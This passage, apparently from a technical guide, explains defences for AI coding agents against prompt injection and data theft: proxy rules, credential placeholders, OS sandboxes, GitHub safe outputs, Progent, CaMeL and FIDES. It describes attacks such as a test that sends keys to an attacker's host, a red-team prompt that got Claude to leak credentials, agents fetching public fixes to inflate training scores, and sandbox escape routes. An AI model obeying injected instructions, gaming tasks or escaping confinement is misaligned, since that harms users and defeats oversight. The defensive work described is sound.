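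HTTP methods also don't reliably show what a request does. Git commonly uses POST even to download code over the web, so a rule that allows only GET can stop an agent from fetching a repository. A path rule can separate Git downloads from uploads. Some services use GraphQL, a query language in which a read and a deletion can have the same path and method. OpenShell can examine the request body and apply rules to the operation it contains.

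The best account of why an owner might need path rules comes from training, where the aim was to stop agents from fetching answers. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work as an organisation of agents, partly on software repairs whose solutions were already public. In one set of tasks, they removed the later history from the agents' copies of each repository. A later audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

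The researchers could not always cut off the network, because setting up a task involved downloading software. Instead, they gave each sandbox its own policy, an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. Ready-made rules for common package registries come next, and any request that matches no rule is denied.

The order of the rules matters because the public registry for the Go programming language can serve later versions of the repository that an agent is supposed to repair. The researchers therefore put rules denying that repository and its copies before the general rule that allows the registry. In Codex, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, so the order makes no difference, but an owner cannot deny a broad group of hosts and then allow one of them.

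Path rules take more work than host rules because whoever writes them has to know how a service structures its URLs and which of its features can be used for other purposes. To write the Go rules, the researchers had to know that a package registry also provides repository history, which is not obvious from its name.

### Rules by program

OpenShell also checks which program is making a connection. Each block of its policy lists hosts and the programs that may contact them, and a request must match a host and a program in the same block. The coding agent's owner could let the package installer contact the registry but not the code host. If the altered test ran as a program that no block listed, it could not reach the registry or the code host.

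A program's file name doesn't reliably show what it contains, so OpenShell records a digital fingerprint of each authorised program the first time it runs. If the fingerprint later changes, the proxy refuses the connection. This catches an agent that replaces an approved program during a session, but a program altered before its first run would still be accepted.

A larger problem is that an approved program may run code that someone else wrote. OpenShell can authorise a connection if the owner has listed either the program making it or a program that directly or indirectly started that one. If the owner lists the agent's own program, as NVIDIA's tutorial suggests for real workloads, the altered test could be allowed to connect because the agent started it. Listing the Python interpreter would cause the same problem for a test written in Python. Program rules are therefore most useful for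 tools with a narrow job, and NVIDIA advises owners to list specific programs instead of broad patterns.

### Credentials added at the proxy

The coding agent's key could not leak from the agent's environment if it were never there. For many services, an inspecting proxy can keep the key out by adding it to each outgoing request. With Cloudflare's outbound Workers, the owner writes a short function that adds the key to requests for a particular host before forwarding them. The function can also choose a different key for each sandbox, so that two agents using the same code host have different permissions.

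OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder that looks like a credential to programs. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value only when a request goes to a host, port and path that the owner has authorised for that credential. If the altered test sent the placeholder to collector.example and the firewall failed to block it, the attacker would receive a useless string.

The agent can still use the credential through the proxy. An injected instruction might tell the agent to delete a repository, and the proxy would add the real credential to that request unless a method or path rule blocked it. Keeping the credential at the proxy also does not protect the company's private code, which the agent has to read to do its job. A key that a program uses locally, for example to sign a file, cannot be kept at the proxy.

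Short-lived tokens are an alternative, since a stolen token soon stops working. The agent receives proof of its identity and exchanges it for temporary access to a service. Cloudflare objects that many services do not support this exchange. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in recommending its own proxy, but the limitation does affect anyone whose code host or registry accepts only ordinary tokens.

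Credentials can also stay in a separate tool that runs outside the agent's environment. The agent calls the tool to fetch a repository, for example, and the tool makes the authenticated request. Anthropic points out that this requires no TLS inspection, because the agent never makes the encrypted connection. The Kubernetes architecture likewise keeps credentials in the servers behind its gateway. However, every service needs a tool, whereas a proxy can handle any service that uses ordinary web requests.

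### Changing the policy during a session

Setting up an environment often requires more network access than the agent's task does. Cloudflare gives the example of a sandbox that downloads its libraries from GitHub and the JavaScript registry npm, then loses most of its network access. This limits how long the wider allow-list applies, but changing the policy can leave a gap in enforcement.

Many proxies decide whether to allow a connection when it opens. Suppose the set-up policy permits all hosts, and a hostile package opens a connection to collector.example during set-up. If the proxy then applied the stricter policy only to new connections, the package could keep the old one open and use it to send out data the agent produced later, even though the allow-list looked correct.

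Zarov and colleagues designed their system to prevent this. The software that manages the task requests the new policy before the agent runs its first command and waits until the policy is in force. By then the system has closed every connection opened under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply from an outside server. Every new request has to satisfy the new rules. Any legitimate download still running would fail, so set-up has to finish before the switch.

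The researchers enforce the network rules through the proxy and the new Kubernetes network policy. Both sit outside the sandbox, which is essential because the agents have administrator rights inside it and can rewrite almost any file there, including the system's own tools. The researchers therefore decided to trust nothing inside the sandbox. Even if the agents disabled every proxy setting in their environment, they could not alter the proxy or the policy.

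### Logging and audit mode

A proxy can record every request in one place. When OpenShell refuses a connection, it logs the host, port, program and reason. If the host is permitted but the proxy refuses the specific request, it also logs the method and path. Owners can use these entries to find hosts they forgot to approve and to detect attacks. Podala Narasimha considers a sudden increase in refusals at the tool gateway a strong sign that an injection attempt is under way.

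A leak through an approved destination causes no refusals, so the owner would have to find it among the permitted requests. Logs of those requests are more useful if they include full web addresses, but the addresses may contain the leaked secrets, so anyone who collects them has to protect the log.

Both OpenShell and the Avalon-M1 proxy have an audit mode, which records violations without blocking them, so an owner can test new rules without interrupting the agent's work. In OpenShell, audit mode is the default for rules on methods and paths. If an owner wrote a rule permitting only GET requests to the code host, the proxy would log the agent's POST requests but still forward them. OpenShell enforces host rules from the start, so collector.example would remain blocked, but requests to the attacker's repository on code.example would go through. NVIDIA recommends switching to enforcement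 once the rules match the intended traffic. An owner can confirm the change by trying a forbidden request from inside the sandbox, as NVIDIA's tutorial does, and checking that it fails.

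## What sandboxing adds

The firewall in the previous section ran outside the agent's container, where the agent could not tamper with it. Many coding agents instead run on a developer's own computer, under the developer's account, with no firewall between their commands and the internet. A sandbox can provide that barrier. It is an execution environment in which the operating system or virtualisation limits access to files, processes and the network.

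### Why the operating system has to confine the code

Suppose the agent runs the altered test on the developer's laptop, where the harness has started a proxy and configured programs to use it. Without a sandbox, the test runs with all of the developer's permissions. It can ignore the proxy settings, and it may also be able to stop the proxy, add a host to the allow-list, or leave behind a program that connects after the agent has finished.

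Child processes inherit a sandbox's limits, so the test cannot escape them by starting another program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, describes how a sandbox can make a proxy compulsory on a single machine. The sandboxed process can reach the internet only through a local channel to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. If the test ignores its proxy settings, it cannot reach the internet.

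Amazon Web Services (AWS) applied the same idea more widely in Strands Box, a sandbox for agents on Macs. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic all pass through checkpoints that block anything no rule permits. Marc Brooker of AWS describes the sandbox as a way to ensure that nothing leaves without passing these checks.

In February 2026, a researcher on an internal red team at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Twenty-five runs of one prompt don't establish a general success rate, but they show a weakness in defences that look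 for instructions the user did not give, because here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

### Why file and network limits need each other

If the sandbox restricts only file access, the altered test can send collector.example anything it can read. Anthropic's example is a user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

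If the sandbox limits only the network, the test can still change files that programs outside the sandbox use. For example, it could add the attacker's code to a start-up file that the developer's shell runs whenever she opens a terminal. That code would then run outside the sandbox with full network access, even though the proxy had worked correctly.

A write allow-list closes this route. It names the directories where the agent may create or change files, and the operating system refuses writes anywhere else. NVIDIA's red team includes it among the three controls it calls mandatory:

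- block network access except to known-good destinations;
- block writes to files outside the workspace;
- block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The rule on configuration files is separate because some of them, including those that define hooks, are inside the workspace.

NVIDIA recommends limits on reading but does not require them, presumably because a secret the agent can read does little harm if the agent has nowhere to send it. That reasoning is weaker when an attacker can make use of an approved destination, so an owner whose agent can post to a public code host has good reason to restrict reading too. NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's environment, sandboxing the whole development tool, giving the sandbox its own kernel, and clearing it out so that code and secrets do not accumulate.

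These rules would stop some legitimate work, so NVIDIA arranges them in tiers. A company-wide deny-list protects sensitive files, and no user can override it. Within the workspace, the agent can read and write without asking, except to its configuration files. The owner can add narrow exceptions, such as permission to read one key. Everything else requires the user's approval.

Some users want to restrict only network access. kai_kou reports in *Claude Code v2.1.216で「書き込みは自由・通信だけ制限」が可能になった* that this version of Claude Code can allow unrestricted writes while still limiting the network. The post is about tools such as kubectl and terraform, which may need to write outside the project. Limiting only the network is safer than turning off the sandbox altogether, but by Anthropic's argument the network limit is then easier to escape than if writes were restricted too.

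### How much the sandbox shares with the host

A program must make a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, to do most things beyond calculation, including opening a file, starting another program or connecting to another machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls and how many of them reach the host machine's kernel.

The lightest Linux sandboxes use the host's kernel and restrict what a process can see or request. Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the machine. Bubblewrap, a small tool that can run without administrator rights, uses them to build a file tree from directories the owner has chosen, some of them read-only. It can also give the process a network with no outside connection.

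Seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. For example, it can block a process from creating a network socket, but it can't filter requests to open a file by file name. With Landlock, a process can permanently give up access to all files outside certain directories. Newer versions can also restrict network connections by port, though not by host name.

OpenAI's Codex combines these tools on Linux. According to harness-architecture's *Sandbox execution*, which examines the Codex source code, bubblewrap restricts file access, seccomp blocks network access, and Landlock serves as a backup. With all of these tools, the agent's code runs on the host's kernel, so the isolation fails if that code can exploit a kernel bug through a permitted system call. It also fails if the owner's rules allow access they should block.

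macOS has Seatbelt, in which the kernel checks a process's actions against a written profile. The process shares the kernel and many background services with the rest of the Mac. A bug in either could let it out, and so could a profile that permits too much.

A container packages a program with its own file system and runs it in namespaces, usually with limits on memory and processor time. The container looks like a separate machine from the inside, but it uses the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let the program escape. An owner can also undo the isolation by giving the container extra privileges or access to sensitive host directories.

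gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary process, answers the program's system calls itself, and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host. The host's kernel is still shared, but the program can no longer call it directly. An attacker would normally need to break gVisor's kernel first and then find a bug in the host's kernel that the remaining calls can reach.

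A micro-virtual machine, such as those that Firecracker runs, has its own complete kernel and shares the host's physical processor. Firecracker and KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that manages virtual machines, create the virtual hardware it runs on. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still needs a flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the processor to escape to the host.

In every case, security depends on the trusted computing base, which AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* describes as the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly. Extra controls can enlarge this base. Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box requires trusting more code, including complex interpreters, than some alternatives do, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

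Anthropic uses several of these mechanisms: gVisor for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service, Seatbelt or bubblewrap for Claude Code, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work. The company reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual-machine software have been dependable, while its own allow-list proxy failed. This is one company's account, but a plausible explanation is that attackers have been testing the standard components for much longer. A team that already uses one of these components may gain more from reviewing its own proxy than from moving to stronger isolation.

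Stronger isolation also has practical drawbacks. Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside, which let Claude help the user diagnose a failed start. Customers' security software, which runs on the host, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

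### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* documents the sandbox for Bash, the shell in which Claude Code runs commands. Once the user turns the sandbox on, it covers those commands and every process they start. The table shows what would happen if the altered test ran in the sandbox with the default settings.

| What the test tries to do | Default result | How the owner can change it |
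|---|---|---|
| Read the user's SSH keys or cloud credentials | Allowed | Deny reads of those directories |
| Read a cloud key in an environment variable | Allowed | Strip such credentials from commands' environments |
| Change a file in the project | Usually allowed | Deny writes to particular paths |
| Change a shell start-up file | Refused | Permit writes to that path |
| Change Claude Code's settings files | Refused | Edit the files outside the sandbox |
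| Connect to collector.example | Claude Code asks the user | Approve or block the host in advance |

By default, commands can write only to a short allow-list, the working directory and everything below it. Reading works more like a deny-list, with commands able to read the whole computer except certain directories. This broad read access helps programs find their libraries and settings, but it leaves the network limit as the only protection against credential theft. Anthropic shows how to reverse the read rule by denying access to the home directory and allowing access to the project within it.

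Sandboxing differs most from a write limit in how it protects secrets that nobody meant to give the agent. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for an open-source project, lists three cases to guard against, none of which a write limit would stop. An agent might read a password file to save the user a step, obey a request for credentials hidden in a security report, or inherit keys through environment variables.

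The proxy outside the sandbox starts with no approved hosts. It checks only the host name unless the owner replaces it with one that inspects traffic. When several working copies share one Git repository, the sandbox allows writes to the shared Git directory so that the agent can save its changes. It still blocks writes to the hooks and configuration there, since Git may run those hooks later outside the sandbox.

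Claude Code's other tools do not run in this sandbox. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules in the harness. Leaving an editing tool outside the sandbox is less worrying than leaving a shell command outside it, because the editing tool makes only the change in the tool call and doesn't run other people's code. Tool servers are separate programs and could do much more than edit files. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the user's real desktop, with a permission prompt for each application. An owner who wants wider coverage can run the entire Claude Code process inside the same sandbox software, which Anthropic provides as a separate package.

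Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Docker does not work inside it, so Anthropic tells users to add Docker to a list of excluded commands. Some command-line tools for GitHub and cloud services can fail under Seatbelt, and Anthropic suggests excluding those too. Such tools often hold credentials and can change remote systems, and the sandbox's network rules do not apply if an injected instruction leads the agent to run one.

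Claude can also ask the user to approve rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox. An administrator can disable this option but cannot stop developers from adding to the list of commands excluded from the sandbox, which leaves a gap in an otherwise strict company policy.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits can run without user approval. The figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

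### Scoring the strength of a sandbox

Products with very different protections all call themselves sandboxed. In March 2026, a developer proposed a common way to compare them, explained in georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*. It gives separate scores to seven layers: isolation of the code, resource limits, files, the network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The accompanying text of the *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* defines the strength scale:

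- 0: nothing enforces a limit.
- 1: the confined process can avoid the limit, as with proxy settings that a program is free to ignore.
- 2: a separate program enforces a limit that the process cannot avoid, but the operator can change it from outside.
- 3: the kernel enforces a limit that nobody can weaken during the session.
- 4: the resource is absent from the sandbox, or the processor's virtualisation features enforce the separation.

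For code isolation, namespaces with resource limits score 2, and adding seccomp, Landlock or Seatbelt raises the score to 3. gVisor also scores 3, although it exposes much less of the host's kernel than a filtered namespace does. Firecracker scores 4. The scale seems better at separating kinds of enforcement than at ranking products that use the same kind.

The scoring system's best feature is that a high score in one layer cannot offset a low score in another. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, explains the test for data theft. A product passes only if it scores at least 2 for each of files, the network and credentials. Georgebuilds gives Claude Code 3, 3 and 1, and gives E2B, which runs agents in Firecracker virtual machines, 4, 2 and 1, so both fail on credentials. Georgebuilds calls the most common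 set-up, a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, "a false sense of security".

The individual scores are less trustworthy than the method. georgebuilds notes that nearly all of them are based on documentation, without hands-on testing. The scoring rules also cap a layer at 1 if it has an escape hatch. Claude Code has one by default, because it can rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox with the user's approval, yet georgebuilds gives it 3 for isolation. That score seems fair only when an administrator has disabled such reruns.

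Georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. The combined score can be too high when the products interfere with each other. For example, Bubblewrap may fail to start inside an unprivileged container. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case, which Anthropic says considerably reduces security and should be used only when the outer container provides the isolation. The inner sandbox may then be weaker than if Claude Code ran alone.

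### Gaps around a working sandbox

Even a sandbox that the kernel enforces well can fail to protect the user if the agent can write to too many places. If the agent can write to a directory where the user keeps programs, it can replace one that the user later runs outside the sandbox. Narrowing the permitted paths reduces this risk, but the project itself has to stay writable and the user will eventually run the agent's code, so it's still important to review the changes before running them outside the sandbox.

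A path check can also get a file's location wrong because of symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. A link inside a permitted folder may lead to a forbidden one. Anthropic found with Claude Cowork that the software has to resolve the link before checking the path. Cowork also lets the user share a folder as read-only, or as writable with deletion disabled, which limits the damage if Claude misuses a folder it is allowed to access.

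Unix sockets on the host, which let programs on the same machine communicate, create a different gap. A process may use one to have a program outside the sandbox act for it, even though the sandbox itself is intact. For example, access to Docker's socket effectively gives a process control of the host, because Docker carries out its requests with much greater privileges. Claude Code on Linux needs a seccomp filter to block these sockets, and the filter is optional, so an owner should check that it is present. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, which describes the sandbox for agents on GitLab's Duo platform, warns against enabling the option to allow all Unix sockets except in trusted environments.

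Code can also run before the protection begins. Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities of this kind in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a developer opened a stranger's repository, and Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether she trusted the folder, so a hook in those settings could run before she answered. The designers had treated settings on the local disk as safe to load. Anthropic now delays reading and running project settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

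GitLab's set-up scripts run outside the sandbox by design. GitLab's *Security considerations* explains that these scripts have access to the token of whoever starts the agent, even if somebody else wrote them. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration can therefore influence code that runs with a colleague's credentials. The sandbox cannot contain that code, so the project has to control who can edit the configuration.

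GitLab also found that its own sandbox settings file was in a temporary directory where the agent could write (*Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*). Editing the file would not have changed a sandbox that was already running, but its location left the policy under the agent's control. In GitLab's current documentation, the file is in a separate directory and the agent has no write access to it.

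### When the sandbox cannot start

By default, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without its sandbox if a component the sandbox requires is missing. This is called failing open. An administrator can make Claude Code fail closed instead, which means it refuses to start.

GitLab made the same initial choice for Duo, which runs agents as automated jobs and uses Anthropic's sandbox software. The sandbox needs permission to create namespaces, which some job environments don't grant. If the permission or the software is missing, the job still runs, with a warning in its log but without the network policy. The agent can then reach any host that the machine running the job can reach. GitLab later warned that a job can run normally while unprotected.

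In the earlier calculation, h was the chance that enforcement has a gap, and f was the chance that a single try finds it. If the sandbox failed to start in one job out of ten, h would be at least 0.1, and f would be 1 in those jobs because the first connection to collector.example would succeed. With a = 0.05, the risk from these jobs alone would be 0.005 on the first try, a thousand times the five in a million calculated for a gap that is hard to find.

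Vendors have an understandable reason to fail open, letting agents run without a sandbox when sandboxing fails. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a 3 June incident in which a change to the default configuration required a type of connection the sandbox's proxy did not support. New and uncustomised projects could not start their agents while sandboxing was active. Customers notice such a failure at once, whereas a job without a sandbox appears to work normally. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default deny applies here too, because somebody will repair a failure they can see.

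GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes jobs fail when the sandbox is unavailable. The owner of a top-level group, or an administrator of a self-managed installation, can turn it on for every project in it, and a project cannot turn it off in its configuration file. Existing users keep the old behaviour until an owner or administrator turns the setting on.

GitLab acknowledges a gap in the new setting. It checks whether the sandbox command is present in the job, but a project that supplies its own container image or set-up script could give that name to a program that doesn't isolate anything. The requirement therefore catches accidental omissions more reliably than deliberate evasion by someone who controls the project.

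A similar ambiguity can arise when the sandbox does start but nobody has written a network policy. Docker now blocks all hosts when the allow-list is empty. Accounts created before that change have an explicit rule allowing all hosts, so with the same empty list their sandboxes can contact any host that no deny rule blocks. An owner cannot tell from the list alone which behaviour to expect.

GitLab recommends a firewall on the host or a Kubernetes network policy for jobs that may run without a sandbox. Either one is enforced outside the job, so it limits the job's connections even if the sandbox never starts.

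## Restricting what is written as well as where

A working firewall or sandbox still lets the coding agent connect to code.example, which hosts the attacker's repository as well as the company's. The same problem arises with a mail service that delivers to any address, or a database that holds customer records in one table and a public price list in another. Some engineers therefore consider rules based on host names too coarse, and apply rules to each write operation and the data in it.

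### Checking the arguments of a tool call

A gateway in front of the agent's tools can check the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name. It checks an allow-list for the recipient of an email, the repository for a comment or the table for a new record. It could let the coding agent comment in the company's repository but refuse comments in the attacker's.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can often do this with path rules, but the gateway's rule is easier to write because a tool call has the repository in a named field. The difference matters more for email, where programs often send every message to the same server and path and put the recipient in the request body.

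Podala Narasimha wants the check to also cover the user who gave the agent its task. The gateway can exchange the user's credential for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool then permits only actions that both are allowed to take. Otherwise a junior employee could use a shared agent to change systems she isn't allowed to change herself.

A gateway cannot check a call that bypasses it, such as one an agent makes directly with a stolen token. Podala Narasimha therefore adds rules at the service itself. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program run, but they cannot stop it from choosing zero, which would shut the program down. An admission policy can rule out zero because Kubernetes checks the content of each change against it. The sample policy stops agents from scaling a program to zero, deleting it or modifying anything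 in the cluster's control areas, whether or not the request went through the gateway.

A company usually cannot add such rules to a public code host. GitHub has an alternative for agents that run on its own service, which is to give them no write access.

### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the security design of Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents as automated jobs, for example whenever someone files an issue. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to write where it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use. The agent can therefore only propose a write, and a separate job decides whether to perform it. GitHub calls these proposals safe outputs. If the coding agent ran on this system, a comment would go through these steps:

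1. The repository's owner lists the types of write the agent may request and the maximum number of each. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives a default of one comment per run, on the issue that started the job.
2. A new issue starts the job. The agent runs in a container behind a firewall with read-only access to GitHub. Other containers hold the credentials for its model provider and tool servers.
3. The agent calls a comment tool, which checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file. Nothing appears on GitHub yet.
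4. When the agent has finished, the system stores the file and passes it to the next job.
5. A second AI model reviews the requests and any code changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it can stop the workflow but has no permission to write.
6. A final job, which has write access, checks each request and posts the comment if it passes.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets a fixed order for the checks in the last step. The job checks the format again, counts the requests, cleans the text and removes links to unapproved domains. It then checks the target repository and resolves references to other items before contacting GitHub's interface. If the agent has requested more writes of one type than the owner allows, the job rejects all of them.

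The best part of this design is how it chooses the destination. By default, the job takes the issue number from the event that started the workflow, so the agent has no argument to falsify. The agent can choose another issue only if the owner has set the target to an asterisk. To allow writes to other repositories, the owner has to list each one by its exact name, without wildcards. Without a list, the agent can write only to its own repository. An instruction to post the key in the attacker's repository would fail because the owner hasn't listed that repository, even if the owner had never heard of it.

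Owners can allow limited choices where a task needs them. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the agent may propose changes to a different branch only if that branch matches a pattern the owner has configured. Delaying the writes complicates some tasks. An agent that has to create an issue and then refer to it does not yet know the issue's number, so GitHub uses a temporary identifier, which the final job replaces with the real number.

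One threat in GitHub's specification concerns a component that holds a GitHub token and has to find the local copy of a repository. The component can't rely on a folder's own settings to identify its repository, because the agent can write to the workspace and could create a folder with false settings. GitHub now consults a list compiled before the run, and checks the target repository against the allow-list before using the result. The agent still controls the content of any change that gets through.

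The main gap for the coding agent is the lack of control over what it writes. The attacker filed the issue and will read the replies, so a single permitted comment can deliver a key. GitHub removes secrets it knows about and scans for text that looks like a credential, but acknowledges that the scan may miss unfamiliar formats and obfuscated credentials. Rahman and Kim's check for encoded secrets failed for the same reason. Keeping the key out of the agent's container protects it better than scanning does.

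### Progent: a policy for each task

A fixed allow-list suits an agent that does the same job on every run. A personal assistant may need to email a client for one task and nobody for the next, so a list that covers all its tasks gives an attacker many recipients to choose from. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write a separate policy for each task and ordinary code to enforce it.

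A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow a message only if the recipient is "alice", or only if the recipient matches a pattern. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It then returns the reason to the agent so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

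In the main Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow Slack posts only to that user. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

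The difficulty is that the model updates the policy after reading the same emails that may contain an attack. Shi and colleagues handle this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed one, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, a person or a rule configured in advance must approve the change. Instructions injected into an email might lead the model to propose a policy that newly allows sending mail, but Progent would not adopt it without that approval.

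Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while instructions hidden in the tool results are meant to divert them. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

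In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every proposed expansion automatically to represent a careless user. The low rates are therefore little evidence of how well the solver works, and mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. A first policy with no updates already brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the amount of reviewing might be manageable.

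*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a malicious tool result might lead Progent to relax its policy. The second objection appears to concern a version without the solver. The solver now catches any such relaxation, if somebody reviews it properly. The first objection still holds, because the solver can compare two policies but cannot determine whether either is right for the task.

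Progent also does not stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but allows any text. The same kind of rule would let the coding agent put the key in its one permitted comment.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places its use in agents in a tradition that includes Denning's 1976 work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source.

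Data derived from several sources inherits the strictest combination of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

Let S be the set of people who may read some data, and R the set of people who can read a destination. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send the data there only if

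R ⊆ S

so that everyone who can see the destination already has the right to see the data. A separate integrity rule allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The confidentiality rule does not prevent prompt injection. It limits what an injected instruction can reveal.

For the coding agent, S for the issue contains everyone, since anyone can read it, while S for the key contains only the key's owner. The agent can post a comment based on the issue back to the issue page, but not one based on the key, because R for that page contains everyone. Encoding or paraphrasing the key makes no difference, since S depends on what the text came from and not on how it looks.

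The table compares this rule with the two kinds of allow-list for the case where the attacker's repository is public and the system tracks the labels correctly.

| What the agent tries to write | Host allow-list | Argument allow-list | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment about the bug on the given issue | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Comment with the encoded key on the given issue | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
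| Public text in the attacker's repository | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| The key in the attacker's repository | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

If an owner wants the agent to comment only on its own issue and never include text derived from the key, they need both the argument allow-list and the confidentiality rule.

GitHub has added coarse rules of this kind. In March 2026 it announced plans for controls based on whether a repository is public and on the role of whoever wrote an item. By October, the default settings in its specification restricted workflows from sending private data to public repositories or logs. The specification also assigned each run one of four trust levels and stored each level's memory separately, so that a low-trust run could not plant false data for a high-trust run to use later. These rules apply to whole repositories and runs, so they are much easier to operate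 than labels on individual pieces of data.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Labels are hard to use with a language model because once the key is in its input, any later output might depend on the key. Willison's dual-LLM pattern avoids some of this mixing by using two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a privileged model that can use tools but never sees untrusted data, which is instead read by a quarantined model with no tools.

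CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), builds on this pattern. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. To extract information from untrusted text, the program passes the text to the quarantined model. A custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call.

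Suppose a user asks an agent to send a private report to the reviewer named in an email. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the reviewer's address, and sends the report. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step that deletes files, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The interpreter records that this address came from an untrusted email, so a policy can stop the program from sending the report there.

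CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot change the plan, and that values from that data reach a tool only where the policy permits. It does not guarantee that the values are correct. If the policy is too permissive, the report can still go to the wrong person.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work less favourably, reporting a drop of several percentage points in completed tasks and a 2.8× token overhead. Both descriptions could be fair, but a team with thousands of runs a day would notice the drop and the overhead.

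A plan fixed in advance works poorly for the coding agent, because to repair an unknown bug it has to read the report, look at the code and decide what to try next. A privileged model that never sees the report can plan little more than fetching it and requesting a summary.

### FIDES: hiding data until the agent needs it

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to support more of these tasks. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result, and tracks a single label for everything in the model's input. When a tool returns data that would make this label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

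For example, if a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model can pass the variable containing the emails to the Slack tool without reading it. If the user wants a summary, a quarantined model can write one into a second variable. In both cases, the text of the emails does not influence the choice of tool or recipient. An injected instruction might still spoil the summary, such as by making it empty.

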